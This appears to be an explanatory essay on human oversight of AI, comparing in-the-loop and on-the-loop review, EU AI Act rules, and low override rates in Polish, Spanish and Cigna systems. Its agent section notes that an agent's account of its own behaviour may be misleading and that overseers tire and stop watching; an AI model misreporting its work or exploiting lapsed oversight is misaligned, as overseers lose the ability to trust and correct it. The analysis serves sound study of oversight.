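# Human Review of AI Systems and the Case for Stakeholder Vetoes

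## What do "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people some power to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Most oversight rules require either a person who reviews the system's outputs or an advisory board, which comments on how an organisation uses AI but whose conclusions the organisation may lawfully ignore. Neither can usually stop a deployment, which means putting an AI system into real use, either publicly or inside one organisation. Some writers would therefore give a binding right of refusal to stakeholders, the people and groups a system affects, whether or not they build, buy or operate it. Workers and city residents are the usual candidates. Judging that proposal requires knowing how much power reviewers already have, which differs greatly between the two common arrangements, "human in the loop" and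 "human on the loop".

### One office, two designs

A hypothetical benefits office uses software to check every claim for signs of fraud and decide whether to pay it or withhold payment. The software issues 2,000 decisions a day. Four reviewers each work seven hours a day, so the office has 28 hours of reviewer time a day.

In a *human in the loop* design, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. If a reviewer must approve every decision, 28 hours spread over 2,000 cases leaves about 50 seconds per case to open the file, see why the software flagged it, compare that with the claimant's papers and decide.

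Now suppose the office changes the rule so that every decision takes effect at the close of the day unless a reviewer stops it. The software flags 100 cases for the reviewers to examine. In this *human on the loop* design, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The reviewers have almost 17 minutes for each flagged case, long enough to telephone the claimant, but the other 1,900 decisions take effect without anyone reviewing them.

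We can't tell from either figure which office treats claimants better. Fifty seconds might be plenty for a claim with one obvious error but far too little for one from a self-employed claimant with an irregular income. Seventeen minutes helps only if the software flags the right 100 cases. If most of its mistakes are among the claims it rates as clear-cut, the reviewers spend the day on the wrong files. We would need evidence from real reviews to know how often reviewers catch mistakes.

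The designs are easier to tell apart when the reviewers do nothing. Suppose all four are off sick. In the in-the-loop office, the software keeps producing decisions but none takes effect, so 2,000 files are left for the next morning. In the on-the-loop office, all 2,000 decisions take effect, including the wrong ones, and a claimant could not tell that anything was different that day. The pressure on the reviewers differs too. If reviewers in the loop slow down, managers can see the backlog and have a reason to hurry approvals along. Slower review on the loop creates no backlog, and the harm falls on the people the software wrongly refused.

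### From levels of automation to Directive 3000.09

Engineers were describing this difference long before the current wave of AI. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's levels of automation, from 1978, rank designs by how much the computer does and how much it leaves to the person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, quote two neighbouring levels from the version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". These are the two benefits offices, one step apart on the scale. (The "veto" at level 6 stops a single output. The usual word for that is an *override*, a reviewer's decision to reject or change one particular AI output, and it is a much smaller thing than a veto over deployment.)

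Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment of machine authority, when the person's role has changed in kind. They have a point, because if nobody opens a claimant's file, the decision waits for approval at level 5 but takes effect without it at level 6.

The loop vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense set American policy on these weapons in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, and revised it in January 2023. Under the definitions in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without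 further input, but its operators can override it. These two categories correspond closely to "in the loop" and "on the loop," respectively.

The directive gives a "fire and forget" homing munition as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. The operator doesn't have to do anything after launch, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target beforehand. The operator may choose a group of targets, so one human act can cover many of them. Similarly, a reviewer in the benefits office who ticks "approve all" on a batch of 500 claims would still be in the loop.

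The directive also does not require a person to approve each target. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense text require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again did not explain "appropriate levels."

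American military practice may be moving from "human in the loop" towards "human on the loop". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future shift from "human in the loop" systems, where a person initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the official meant the present and the doctrine describes the future. The doctrine also uses "human in the loop" more strictly than most people do, since it requires a person to initiate an action and not just approve one that a machine proposed. A Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono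 ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum of early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained in July that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Civilian usage is looser still. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to any system in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, so it covers both benefits offices. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems where the AI is in control and people merely guide or correct it, such as fraud detection in which the AI flags transactions and humans confirm. In their terms, a doctor who picks a treatment from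 options drawn up by software is working with "AI-in-the-loop". A buyer therefore needs to ask whether a vendor who promises a human in the loop means a person who must approve every output or a person who labels some training data.

In 2019 the European Union's expert group on AI included a third term in its ethics guidelines, *human in command*, meaning human authority over whether, when and how an AI system is used. In the benefits office, the person in command is the director, who decided to buy the software, chose which claims it handles and could switch it off. The Pentagon similarly requires an additional senior review of some autonomous weapons before formal development and before fielding. The Department of Defense said its 2023 policy revision clarified which weapons need this review, which is separate from the operator's power to override a weapon in use.

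### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose defining the two terms by causes rather than by the spatial picture of people in or on something. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this involvement *constitutive* and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without them, but they could step in to prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. They call this involvement *corrective* and compare the person to a switch. "By default" means what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes, which is a more formal version of the sick-day question.

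The test gives clear answers in some cases where intuitions are unclear. A mandatory signature is a gate, however mechanically the official signs, because nothing happens without it. A supervisor who watches a screen all afternoon and rightly leaves everything alone is a switch, because their attention changed no decision that day, although they would have resisted a faulty one. When a supervisor does intervene, that decision depends on them as it would have depended on a gatekeeper, so the two roles can look identical to someone observing a single case. The difference is visible only over the whole run of cases, since the gatekeeper is necessary for every decision and the supervisor only for those they changed.

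Timing matters as well, at least for people on the loop. Baum and Laux separate three modes:

- *Synchronous* involvement comes before the decision takes effect. The on-the-loop benefits office works this way, since its reviewers have until the close of the day.
- *Asynchronous* involvement comes afterwards. A weekly audit of the decision log can lead the office to retune the software for next week, but it does nothing for Monday's claimant unless some separate appeal exists.
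- *Anticipatory* involvement comes beforehand, through limits on what the system may do. The office might forbid the software to withhold more than one month's payment. For this to count as involvement, and not just as ordinary design, someone has to be able to inspect the results and revise the limit.

Which label applies also depends on what counts as "the decision". Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but can influence emergency braking only by adjusting the settings in advance. Asking whether "the car" has a human in the loop is therefore not useful. The same is true of a benefits system that pays claims automatically but sends every proposed prosecution to an official.

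Arrangements for human review also differ in whether the person forms a judgment independently of the machine. Baum and Laux call an arrangement *complementary* when the person could have reached the same judgment by other means, as when a judge weighs a risk score against the rest of the file. They call it *hybrid* when the machine has partly shaped what the person sees. Their example is an intensive-care clinician who, after long use of an early-warning system, has come to picture dangerous patients the way the system's models represent them. Such a clinician can still override an alert, but oversight requires some ability to assess the system from outside it, and long familiarity weakens that ability.

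Baum and Laux's most contestable claim is that a person can be in the loop and provide no oversight at all. A reviewer who must click "approve" 2,000 times and never thinks about it satisfies the causal definition but protects nobody. Baum and Laux use this to compare two European rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on that wording a perfunctory human click might be enough to avoid the restriction. The EU AI Act requires *effective* oversight, which they read as requiring a working switch, meaning someone prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. They conclude that a good switch may protect people better than a gate where the reviewer approves decisions without thinking.

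That seems right, but it is partly true by definition, since Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone outside the chain of decision. A conscientious official who spends 17 minutes on a file and then approves it is overseeing the software in the ordinary sense, but on their account that official must hold two roles at once. They accept this and treat it as a design problem, because a person who has to keep the process running makes a poor critic of it. Where no one else is available, they recommend another overseer higher in the organisation, or a system that shows reviewers where their judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

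### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its human oversight rule applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. The rule, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14* on 27 July 2026, is mostly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, and must either build in oversight measures or identify ones for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. The measures must be appropriate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

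The people assigned to oversight must then be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
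- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

This list does not require a person to approve each output, so both benefits offices could in principle comply. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. The European Commission's *Article 26* offers a stronger basis for challenging the 50-second review because it requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support.

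The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement puts humans in the loop, though Baum and Laux read the article that contains it as requiring humans on the loop. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement also doesn't apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match does the most damage.

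Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, places access to essential services in the December 2027 group, which would probably include software that decides on benefits.

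Article 14 will probably apply to a benefits office's software, but not necessarily from December 2027. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its software in 2027 and doesn't change the design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years after December 2027 before Article 14 applied.

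### Deciding a case and deciding a deployment

The words "in any particular situation" in Article 14 limit the reviewer's power to individual cases. Suppose the reviewers in the on-the-loop office find all 100 of their flagged cases wrong on Monday and override them. This helps those 100 claimants, but the software still issues another 2,000 decisions on Tuesday.

Whoever presses the stop button halts the whole system and not just one output, but Article 14 gives that person no say over when the system starts again. Under Article 26, the deployer must suspend use when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. The same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. An employer must inform workers who will be affected and their representatives before using a system in the workplace, but Article 26 does not require their agreement.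 Some of the Act's outside checks also apply only to a single case. Police who want to search recorded footage for a suspect by biometric means must generally get authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority. They must stop if it refuses, but the refusal covers only that search and leaves the system in place.

Reviewers in the loop can block a system's decisions only as long as the deployer lets them. In a true in-the-loop design, nothing takes effect without approval, so reviewers who refused to approve anything would effectively shut the system down. Their combined power therefore resembles a veto. But the director of the benefits office can reassign them, or change the rule so that decisions take effect at the end of the day unless somebody objects, which would put the same four reviewers on the loop. An enforceable veto would be different because a court, a regulator or a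 contract would uphold it against the director.

"Human in command" does not give reviewers power over deployment either. The term means that some human has authority over whether to use the system, and in the benefits office that human is the director. The reviewers may know better than anyone how often the software gets a claim wrong, but they can at most advise the director, who may act on their memo or ignore it.

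## How often does a human reviewer change what an AI system does?

Reviewers who can override an AI output protect people only if they do so in the right cases. Few published figures show how often reviewers change outputs. Polish job-centre staff changed about 1 in 170 of the profiles that software gave to unemployed people, and Spanish police changed about 1 in 20 of the risk scores that software gave to victims of domestic violence. A low rate can mean that reviewers approve whatever the software produces or that the software is usually right, so the rate alone doesn't show whether review protects people.

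### The most that overrides can fix

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and reviewers override 30 of its decisions. Even if every override corrects a mistake, 70 mistakes remain. If only 20 overrides correct mistakes and the other 10 reverse correct decisions, 90 decisions are wrong after review (80 of the system's original mistakes and 10 new ones from the reviewers), compared with 100 without it.

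This calculation needs the system's error rate as well as the override rate. An organisation can get the override rate from its own logs. Measuring the error rate is slow, because someone has to work out the right answer in many cases without using the software. For some decisions, such as whether a prisoner is safe to release, the right answer becomes known only years later or never.

### Poland, Spain and an American insurer

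In 2014 Poland's public employment service began using software that sorted every unemployed person into one of three "profiles of assistance". The software drew eight of its 24 answers from data the service already held, such as age and education, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. People in the third profile, roughly a third of the total, lost access to most of the help and had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change a profile if they disagreed with it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry data showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

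The counsellors changed about six profiles in every 1,000. They could have caught every mistake only if the software misplaced no more than six people in 1,000, which is hard to believe of a tool that relied on interviews averaging 5.2 minutes. If it misplaced 50, the counsellors left at least 44 of those mistakes uncorrected.

*Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks automated decision-making, cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The low override rate therefore probably doesn't reflect confidence in the results, though an office could dislike the system and still accept most individual profiles.

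The Spanish figure comes from VioGén, which police use to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer asks her a set of questions, and the software turns the answers into a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score guides her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest risk level to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the score by hand. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Ten years later, officials still gave a figure of about 95% in a New York Times investigation that ran in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either practice hadn't changed or the officials were quoting the old study.

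The same investigation reported that about 14% of the women whom VioGén rated at low risk, and 8% of those it rated at negligible risk, later reported further harm. At that rate, about 140 of every 1,000 women with a low score would report further harm. Even if officers raised 50 of the 1,000 scores (5%), all for women in that group, about 90 women would still come to harm with a low score on file. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 5% figure covers all cases and officers may raise low scores more or less often than others. A low score followed by harm isn't necessarily a mistake, just as a forecaster who gives a 14% chance of rain isn't wrong on the days it rains. We could call those scores errors only if we knew that an attentive officer could have distinguished the 140 women from the other 860.

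The Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had a score of negligible or low risk. That is terrible, but it doesn't give the system's error rate, because the proportion also depends on how many women receive low scores. All these numbers describe the system before the major overhaul that the Spanish government announced in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

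A third public system, Catalonia's RisCanvi, has no exact rate. The software estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and its conclusions go into the report that a judge reads when the prisoner applies for parole. Euronews (2024) cites an audit that found it had directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. Justice professionals can disagree with the software, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* found that their evaluations seem to match its results "in the great majority of the cases".

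The fastest review described here is at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Its PXDX system compares each claim with a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for them. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum from internal records, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time.

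Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster. It also said it was incorrect to say PXDX lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members have since sued in California, arguing that the company fails to give claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require.

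ProPublica did not report how often Cigna's doctors refused to sign. The 1.2-second review time is more informative than an override rate would be, because nobody can open a patient's file that quickly. A doctor had to sign before a denial took effect, so there was a human in the loop, and the required signature was what Baum and Laux call a gate. This clearly illustrates their point that a gate can exist without any oversight.

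### When a low rate is good news

Two offices could both override 3% of their software's outputs but catch very different shares of its errors. In the first, the software might err in 3% of cases and the reviewers catch every error. In the second, it might err in 20% of cases and the reviewers catch fewer than one error in six. To tell the offices apart, someone has to decide a sample of *approved* cases afresh, without seeing what the software recommended.

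RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, shows why a reviewer's agreement is hard to interpret. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who researches algorithmic fairness, reports that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, a prison professional who usually agrees with it may be doing a good job. But Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, says in *RisCanvi* that in most cases people seem to accept the result by default.

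Equal accuracy doesn't fully explain near-total agreement. Suppose the software and an expert each get 70% of yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently. They are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so they agree 58% of the time. At 90% accuracy each, they agree 82% of the time. Real experts use much of the same information as the software, so they will share some of its mistakes and agree with it more often. But if experts who work without the software's score are stricter than the software, and experts who have seen the score nearly always match it, some of the second group have probably moved towards the score. Settling this would require comparing the same experts' decisions with and without the score.

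The Eticas Foundation also cites a finding that 42.7% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rated at high or medium risk of violence did not reoffend while on temporary release. We can't use this figure as an error rate to judge how many scores the professionals should have rejected. The study covered 410 scored prisoners who all got temporary release in 2010, so it leaves out everyone the prisons kept inside, and a medium score is not a prediction that someone will commit a crime.

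Override counts can also miss human influence altogether. Polish counsellors had to fit each answer into a fixed list, and the 22 options for why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor entered a homeless person's difficulty as "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address was the real obstacle. Another would ask whether the person also had health problems, which were on the list. These choices affected the score before the software calculated it, and no log recorded them as overrides. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes such practices as ways staff worked around the system without openly correcting it.

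So Polish staff had more influence than 0.58% suggests, though this may not have helped the unemployed. When counsellors overrode the system, they left a written reason that a supervisor could read. They gave no such reason for choosing between "too much competition" and "health restrictions", and the unemployed person could not see which box they had ticked.

Appeals provide a rough check on the first review, since a second person looks at the case. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no documented history of the deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had it. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified and Cigna paid.

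Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, 95 denials in 100 would stand, whether or not they were right. A later ProPublica report covers requests for advance approval under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appeal about one denial in five and win about 80% of the time. Of every 100 denials, patients appeal roughly 20 and win 16. If a reversal means that the first decision was wrong, the first review let through at least 16 mistakes per 100 denials. We can't apply the 80% rate to the denials that nobody appealed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. We also can't apply it to PXDX, which handles cheaper claims after treatment.

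### What the experiments add

Unlike logs from real offices, experiments can show what would have happened without the software. Researchers know the right answers in advance and can compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred such studies in 2024. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), they found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. By that measure, combining them reduced performance on tasks that involved making a decision and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI wasn't.

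A better model can improve outcomes even if the human-AI combination falls further behind the AI alone. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore doesn't follow. Suppose people working alone get 80% of cases right, the AI alone gets 90%, and people reviewing the AI get 86%. This kind of comparison counts the combination as a failure because it scores four points below the better partner, but the people affected by these decisions are still six points better off than when humans decided alone. If a new model scores 95% and the combination reaches 88%, the gap grows to seven points even though outcomes have improved.

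The meta-analysis does support a narrower worry, that reviewers can make an AI's decisions worse. They did so in both versions of this example, by overriding good outputs or by failing to vet outputs where it would have helped. A rule that requires human review for the sake of accuracy should therefore be based on a test of the particular reviewers and AI system involved. (There may be other reasons to require review, such as having a person who must answer for the decision.) These studies also predate current models, so their averages are a poor guide to how people would do with today's systems.

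In a smaller study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people, all with a background in computer science or psychology. The researchers gave participants two sets of 41 student answers marked by OpenAI's o4-mini model, a sample solution, and 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

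They felt better about other approaches. Some learned where the AI tended to be too generous and looked for undeserved points there. Others concentrated on borderline cases, or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches seem like sensible uses of limited time. A reviewer who takes the third might finish satisfied but miss most of the mistakes, since there's no reason to expect more mistakes among the enjoyable answers. Twelve people in a workshop are too few to show how common any of this is, and they were reporting how the work felt. But their accounts are a reason not to judge a review process by whether reviewers like it.

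### Why reviewers let outputs stand

The most commonly cited cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. A related effect is anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on both. The two call for different responses. A warning about the software's known weaknesses might help a reviewer who trusts it too much, while one who anchors on its answer may need to make a judgment before seeing it.

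Employers can make deference worse by what they tell staff. Polish policy-makers presented the profiling tool as objective and the judgment of front-line officials as subjective. A counsellor who believed this would have found it awkward to type in a reason for trusting her own impression over the tool.

Workload affects review whatever the reviewer's attitude. In 2014 Poland had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and one short-staffed office conducted 60 to 70 profiling interviews a day. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most, or no more than 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. At that speed, some counsellors skipped questions whose answers they thought they knew.

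Evidence of the same effect in Spain is weaker. An Eticas audit of VioGén, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, reports that officers raise the risk score in 5% of cases and do so less often when they feel overworked. According to an elDiario.es article in the same database, interior ministry sources replied that the audit lacked academic rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, while more than five million risk assessments had been made since 2007. Their criticism of the sample is fair, but the same sources confirmed that the ministry had refused Eticas access to the VioGén databases, which might have settled the question.

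Sometimes reviewers lack the information they need to disagree with a system. Former Cigna employees said that the company's doctors saw no patient records when they signed PXDX denials. Without those records, a doctor can see that a test and a diagnosis don't match on Cigna's list, but can't see why the patient's physician ordered the test. Adding doctors or giving them more time wouldn't help if they still had only the information the software used.

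The last cause is fear of blame, which Poland's profiling software encouraged. Counsellors could accept the computed profile without doing anything more, but to change it they had to write a justification, and the program displayed a warning that it registered all such changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail but also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. A counsellor who wrongly changed a profile would be responsible for the mistake, with her written reasons on record, while a mistake in a profile she accepted would be attributed to the software. A careful employee who wanted to keep her job could reasonably decide to change a profile only when she was almost certain it was wrong.

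### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Wilson and colleagues quote several times, makes two arguments against rules that require human oversight. First, the rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the evidence does not support this. Second, the rules do harm because they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm by promising that someone will watch it, then blame that person when things go wrong. Green calls this a "loophole" through which agencies escape accountability, and says that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

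The evidence from Poland, Spain and Cigna bears mainly on the first part. People often fail to oversee these systems well, at least under the conditions their employers gave them. The second part is harder to show because it is a claim about what agencies would have done otherwise. Poland is consistent with it, since the profiling tool was supposed to be advisory, with staff keeping the final say, and staff changed 0.58% of its results. But we don't know that the ministry would have dropped the tool if it could not have promised a final human say. It might have introduced the same software with no override option, which would have been worse for the few people whose profiles staff changed.

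What I take to be Green's most useful point survives this objection.

An agency that promises human review should have to show that its reviewers catch the system's mistakes under the workload they will have before that promise counts in the system's favour.

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without saying what the human does. They also point out that the law can create an incentive to do this. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to mention a human without explaining that role. EU data protection law creates a similar incentive by restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing". Wilson and colleagues don't measure how common humanwashing is, but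 they suggest a fair test for any claim of human involvement, based on what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the oversight duty in the EU AI Act is ineffective in practice. That is premature, because Article 14, which contains the duty, doesn't bind anyone yet, and the two Spanish systems show how review worked without it.

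### Remedies, and what they cost

If seeing the AI's answer first pulls reviewers towards it, they could record their own decision before the software shows its answer. A colleague would then look at any case where the two differed. This directly addresses anchoring, and it makes agreement informative because the reviewer can't have copied the AI's answer.

Deciding every claim from scratch takes reviewers as long as having no software. In the benefits office with 2,000 claims and 28 hours of reviewer time a day, they would again have only 50 seconds per claim. They could, however, decide a random sample properly. Forty claims a day at 17 minutes each would take a little over 11 hours, and after 20 working days the office would have 800 independent decisions to compare with the software's. If 80 of them differed and the reviewers were right each time, the office would know that roughly one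 in ten of the software's decisions was wrong, a figure an override log can't provide. The sample would help people outside it only if the director acted on the results.

Designers have also tried lighter measures. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, mentions "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. Ji objects that this research concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person the decision affects. In Poland, for example, the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the unemployed in case they tried to game it. The only person in the room who knew whether an answer was right therefore could not check it, although showing people their own answers would have taken little effort.

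In theory, an employer could also easily correct the uneven blame by asking for written reasons for a random selection of approvals as well as for overrides. Reviewers could then no longer count on avoiding paperwork by agreeing with the software. Cigna's doctors would first need the patient's file and the time to read it. PXDX saved money because doctors did not review each rejection manually. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, said that doing so would mean hiring many more medical directors.

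### From approving outputs to watching agents

All of these systems produce one output per case, which a reviewer can accept or reject. An AI agent is instead given a goal and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Many agents ask their user for permission as they go, so the user is both the customer and the overseer.

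If a programmer's agent takes 200 actions to finish a task and asks her to approve each one, she spends about 17 minutes clicking at five seconds per request. If she takes a minute to understand each action, she spends more than three hours and might as well have written the code herself. She will be tempted to approve actions without reading them, or to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by letting the agent proceed unless she interrupts it.

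Mitchell and colleagues, writing in August 2026, call the first habit "approval fatigue" and argue that it's only part of the problem. An agent generates plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its account of its own behaviour may be misleading. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

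An override is also less useful when actions depend on one another. Reviewers in the on-the-loop benefits office have until the end of the day to stop a payment decision before it affects the claimant. A programmer who notices at step 150 that her agent misunderstood something at step 20 can stop it, but she then has to find out what the 130 steps in between did. If one of them deleted a file or published private data, stopping the agent won't undo it. It is also hard to judge her oversight from how often she interrupts. She may rarely interrupt because the agent works well or because she has stopped watching, and frequent interruptions may reflect close attention or a bad agent.

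Mitchell and colleagues' boldest claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. They cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and fading skills, and add that careless approvals might feed back into training and reinforce the behaviour that people failed to question. The paper reviews existing work and makes an argument but reports no new measurements, and some of the evidence it cites on agents comes from users' accounts of their own experience. The mechanism is plausible, but it is unclear how fast people lose the ability to oversee agents. The paper proposes remedies such as rotating overseers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, making the software pause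 at well-chosen points and giving people regular practice at the underlying work. These all take time away from the work the agent was supposed to speed up.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 preprint on policing, Relins and Birks argue that a police force cannot, even in principle, both save time with a general-purpose model and review its output meaningfully. With a narrow tool such as a risk score, they say, the officer and the software do different jobs, because the software supplies a number with a known error rate and the officer supplies context. But a general-purpose model that summarises a case file does the officer's own job. To know whether the summary is right, the officer has to work out what a correct summary would contain, and an officer who has done that no longer needs the model.

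The argument is strong for omissions. If a summary leaves out the one witness who contradicts the others, the officer can find the gap only by reading the file. The argument is weaker for mistakes visible on the page, because an officer can check a quoted statement or a date against the original in much less time than it takes to write the summary. Suppose a summary takes an hour to write by hand and its quotations and dates take 15 minutes to check. The force then saves 45 minutes per file but accepts the risk of omissions. If the officer also rereads the whole file to look for omissions, and the full review takes 50 minutes, the force saves only ten. Full review can therefore cancel most of the benefit, but partial review can still be useful. How much a force can safely skip depends on how often the model leaves out something important.

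Relins and Birks say, in effect, that nobody has measured how often human reviewers change what an AI system does in police work. They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until someone has, and an independent national body to have the authority to decide when responsible deployment is possible. That would take the decision away from both the officer who checks the summaries and the force that bought the model.

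## Why do AI advisory boards and public consultations often lack influence?

Most organisations that want an outside opinion on AI appoint an advisory board or consult the people a system will affect, then make the decision themselves. Relins and Birks would instead have police forces hand over the decision. Google, Axon and Meta either asked for outside opinions too late or lost little by not asking.

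### Google's council and Axon's drones

In 2019 Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an eight-member committee meant to guide its development of AI, and dissolved it eight days later. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, put much of the blame on the council's design. Google wanted only four meetings a year and expected members to work without pay. It promised that the council's work would inform its use of AI, but never made clear which projects the council would monitor, whom it would report to or which executive would act on its recommendations.

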